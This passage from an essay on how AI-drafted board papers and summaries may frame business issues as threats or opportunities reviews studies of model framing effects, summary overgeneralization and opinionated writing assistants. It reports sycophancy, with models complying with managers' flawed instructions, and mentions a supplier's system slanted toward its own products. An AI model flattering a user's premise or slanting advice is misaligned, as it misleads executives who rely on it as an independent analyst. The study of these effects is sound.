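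Model families also differed. Mistral's models went from never choosing B to always choosing it, while DeepSeek's went from choosing it 25 per cent of the time to 35 per cent. Claude models often gave neither answer, but when they did choose, they always chose A in the first version and B in the second. Wang and Zhang ran each prompt 20 times at a setting that makes a model's answers vary little, so 20 trials of one model provide much less information than answers from 20 different people would.

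Robinson and Burden (2025), in *Framing the Game*, tested three older models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, on stories that all had the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. GPT-4o cooperated in 72 per cent of the stories about allies and 44 per cent of the stories about enemies. Even when the models' responses identified the game, their choices varied just as much between contexts. But allies and enemies differ in ways that matter, and the stories differed in much more than one word.

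### When the user already has a view

An employee who asks a model to draft a paper has usually put their own label in the request, for example "Write a paper on the threat from this new technology". Models sometimes go along with a user's mistaken premise, which researchers call sycophancy.

Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026), in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, tested Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek 3.2 Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro for sycophancy in business decisions. Their 30 scenarios ranged from daily operations to strategy and included flawed instructions from a manager. Some models challenged the flawed assumptions, while others tended to comply.

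The evidence on sycophancy probably understates how often models keep a user's label when an issue could be called either a threat or an opportunity. A model can point out the error in a flawed instruction, but calling an ambiguous issue a threat is defensible. Even the most critical model in the study might accept that label, as a competent colleague might.

An AI-written paper can mislead executives in a way that ordinary issue selling doesn't. Suppose the sales director tells the committee that a new technology is a threat, and the committee then reads an AI-written paper that agrees. If the director wrote the prompt, the committee has heard one opinion twice, but members who think of the AI system as an independent analyst will count it as two opinions.

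Ozturk Birim and colleagues also asked the models to detect ambiguities, and had people resolve them before the models gave their advice. This improved the advice for every type of decision, with the largest gain in how well it respected the scenario's constraints. People can look up an unclear deadline, but not whether the new technology is a threat or an opportunity, so the most a model can do is point out that both readings fit.

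None of these experiments gave a model an ambiguous strategic issue and counted the labels it wrote. To test this, a researcher could write a fact sheet about the new technology with equally strong signs of loss and gain, then ask a model for a memo in three ways, calling the subject "the threat", "the opportunity" or just "the new technology". The neutral request would show the model's default label, and the difference between the other two would show how much the user's word affects the model's choice. Models change every few months, so the researcher would have to repeat the test for each new one.

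### What a summary leaves out

An AI model may be asked to cut a forty-page market report to one page. Its choice of what to keep can lead executives to see the issue as a threat or an opportunity, even if neither the report nor the summary calls it one.

Some of this is unavoidable. If the report contains four signs of threat and four of opportunity, a summary with room for only three will lean to one side. If the model picked the three at random, all of them would come from the same side one time in seven (8 of the 56 possible selections). A human assistant would face the same problem. But a person usually writes one summary, while a model can write twenty, and the employee can compare them before sending one on.

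Models also have systematic biases. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025), Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee tested ten models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by comparing 4,900 summaries with the original scientific texts. Most models made broader claims than the originals, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. In a direct comparison, the odds of containing a broad generalization were nearly five times as high for the models' summaries as for summaries written by people.

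A model's summary can turn a result about the patients in one trial into a result about patients in general. In the running example, "a few customers on short contracts have asked about the rival's product" might become "customers are asking about the rival's product", which makes the loss sound nearer and larger. If models did the same with signs of gain, the two exaggerations could cancel, but the reader would still lose the qualifications that show how uncertain both are. Peters and Chin-Yee studied scientific texts, which are cautious by convention, and a consultant's report may have fewer qualifications to lose.

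The order of summaries can also affect how readers see an issue. Highhouse and colleagues found that an ambiguous issue looked more like a threat after a series of clear opportunities. An AI system that assembles a board pack from separate summaries may produce such a sequence without anyone choosing it.

### Whether readers adopt the slant

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues tested whether a slanted AI writing assistant influences its users. They asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some of them had an assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. These participants' posts leaned towards the assistant's view, and their answers to a later survey shifted in the same direction.

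The assistant ran on GPT-3, which is very old, but the finding is mostly about people. It suggests that employees who draft with a model may adopt its slant before any executive sees the paper. A manager who starts with no firm view of the new technology may finish the draft believing it is a threat. However, the participants had little at stake, and they were writing about a general question rather than their own firm's money.

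Managers seem to treat advice from algorithms with some caution. Ozturk Birim and colleagues cite studies in which it had a weight of 25 to 30 per cent in the final decision. Researchers usually measure this by asking people for an estimate, showing them the advice and asking again. If a manager first thinks the product line will earn 40 million and the algorithm predicts 60 million, a weight of 25 per cent means the manager's revised estimate is 45 million.

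An executive reading the first paper on a new issue may have no estimate of their own, so the weight they give the draft's label could be much higher than 30 per cent. It could also be lower, because a one-word label is easier to notice and reject than a small shift in an earnings forecast. Ozturk Birim and colleagues also report that people trust AI agents less when the agents seem too autonomous or too human, but an executive who doesn't know that a model wrote the paper can't adjust their trust in this way.

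### How much AI systems already draft

Firms don't publish their board papers, so researchers have measured documents that firms do publish. Weixin Liang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, analyzed 537,413 corporate press releases. They estimated how much of the text came from models by tracking how word use changed after ChatGPT appeared. By late 2024, the estimated share was up to 24 per cent.

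This is an estimate of the share of text, so models could have written a quarter of every release or all of one release in four. It is about two years old, and the share has probably grown. The share in board and strategy papers may be higher or lower. These papers contain confidential figures that some firms don't let employees put into an AI system, but they are also long, frequent and dull to write, which makes a first draft from a model attractive.

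Ozturk Birim and colleagues say that firms increasingly use these models to synthesize complex information and generate strategic alternatives. Strategy papers involve this kind of work, but the statement doesn't show how many of them a model drafts. The estimate below therefore applies to a firm where one drafter, human or AI, already writes all the papers.

### An estimate of leverage

Leverage is how much the drafter's choice of label changes the probability of a decision, with the facts held fixed. To turn it into a number of decisions, we can assume that an executive committee considers 30 strategic issues a year, that half are open to either label, and that the executives keep the drafter's label in 80 per cent of those. That gives 15 issues open to either label, of which 12 keep the drafter's label.

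In the Nuremberg experiments, labeling an issue an opportunity instead of a threat raised the share of decisions to innovate by 7 percentage points in one estimate and 19 in the other. If the drafter calls all 12 of a year's issues opportunities instead of threats, the committee will on average make 0.8 (12 × 0.07) or 2.3 (12 × 0.19) more decisions to innovate that year.

These figures may mislead because the events differed as well as the words. Participants in the threat condition read about a bad development rather than a neutral one labelled as bad, and the label alone would probably have moved them less. They were also members of the public making imaginary choices. In NIM's earlier study, which used stated payoffs, members of the public innovated more under threat, so the direction of the effect depends on the situation.

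Kühberger found that gain and loss wording had an average effect of about 12 points, while Heilman and Miclea found no framing effect in financial problems. Neither result measures the effect of the labels "threat" and "opportunity".

The calculation also compares a drafter who always writes "opportunity" with one who always writes "threat", but few drafters are that consistent. If the previous drafter would have called half the issues opportunities, a new drafter who always writes "opportunity" changes only six labels.

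| Assumed effect of the label | All 12 labels change | Six labels change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 7 points | 0.8 decisions a year | 0.4 |
| 12 points | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| 19 points | 2.3 | 1.1 |

The assumption that executives keep 80 per cent of labels matters just as much. If they kept only 30 per cent, 4.5 issues would remain, and the first column would range from 0.3 decisions at 7 points to 0.9 at 19. The 30 per cent figure is the weight that managers give to algorithmic advice. It is a crude estimate of the share of labels executives keep, because it measures how far people move towards a number.

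A firm couldn't tell which row it was in by watching its own decisions. It would need about 700 issues with each label to detect a 7-point difference reliably, which would take more than a century at 12 issues a year.

### Reasons the leverage could be larger

Changing even one or two decisions a year matters because the issues are strategic, and any of them could determine whether the product line survives. The estimate also counts only the issues that reach the committee. If an AI system scans 300 developments and selects 30, the committee never sees the 270 it rejected.

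Scale matters more for an AI drafter than for a human one, because the slants of several writers in a strategy department partly cancel, while a single model can bring the same slant to every paper. Suppose 1,000 firms use the same model for a total of 12,000 decisions a year on issues that could go either way, and the model leans towards "threat". An effect of 7 percentage points would then change about 840 decisions a year in the same direction (12,000 × 0.07). No single firm would notice, but an industry could underinvest in a new technology because all its firms had read similar memos.

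Firms may also reuse a diagnosis without reassessing the issue, especially if specialist staff spare executives that work. The label in the first paper will then probably reappear in the second paper and the budget request. If it affects the decisions on all three, the estimate is too low because it counts the issue only once.

### Reasons it could be smaller

Executives also learn about issues by talking to customers, reading the press and listening to colleagues who disagree with the memo. Most of the experiments left such sources out, so labels probably had more influence in them than they do at work. Even then, the wording made no significant difference to what the executives in Fredrickson's study recommended.

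The drafter also can't easily predict what effect the label will have. "Threat" lowered innovation in NIM's six scenarios, but it led the newspapers Gilbert studied to commit money, and in König and colleagues' cases a perceived loss did so only when managers felt moderately in control. If the word "threat" made innovation 19 points less likely on six of the 12 issues and 19 points more likely on the other six, it would affect individual decisions but leave the average unchanged. A drafter who wanted more innovation would need to know which issues the word helps and which it hurts.

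Experienced sellers can sometimes know which label to choose. The employees at the high-tech manufacturer, for example, had years to learn how their colleagues thought. A model given only the fact sheet and a one-line request lacks this information, so its choice of label is closer to a guess. The sellers' advantage may not last if firms give their AI systems access to minutes, emails and past decisions, which record a good deal of what a seller learns.

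### Deliberate and accidental slant

A deliberate slant may come from an employee who wants a budget, a consultant who wants the next contract, or a software supplier that has set up its system to favor its own products. Executives know to ask who benefits, and the name on a memo gives them a place to start. That question is harder to answer when AI wrote the paper, because the person named on it may have pasted in a request and changed very little of the result.

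An AI system also makes deliberate slanting easier. If a model calls an ambiguous issue an opportunity in only 20 per cent of its drafts, an employee who wants that label can ask for ten drafts and have an 89 per cent chance (1 − 0.8^10) of getting at least one that uses it. The employee can then truthfully say that the AI system wrote the paper. Even a model that is neutral or leans the other way does not prevent slanting by someone who chooses among its drafts.

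Asking who benefits won't reveal an accidental slant, because no one's interest produced it. The slant may come from a word in the request, from the model's tendencies or from what a summary left out. Slants from requests will partly cancel out across a firm, because some employees write "threat" and others write "opportunity", but a tendency in the model affects every paper it drafts.

A firm can check for accidental slant by changing one word in its request to an AI drafter and comparing the results. If a memo on "the threat from the new technology" and one on "the opportunity in the new technology" recommend different options from the same fact sheet, the request caused the difference. The check takes a few minutes and would be hard to do with a human analyst, who would remember the first memo while writing the second. It won't catch an employee who chose the fact sheet to suit the conclusion,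 because both memos would start from the same selected facts.

Asking the model to leave out the label and give both sides of every option would reduce accidental slant further, though the model would still choose which facts to include. Deliberate slant needs a different remedy, such as having someone with other interests write a second paper from the original sources. In the running example, the head of the old product line and the engineers could each submit a paper. The committee could then debate the two labels, knowing who chose each.
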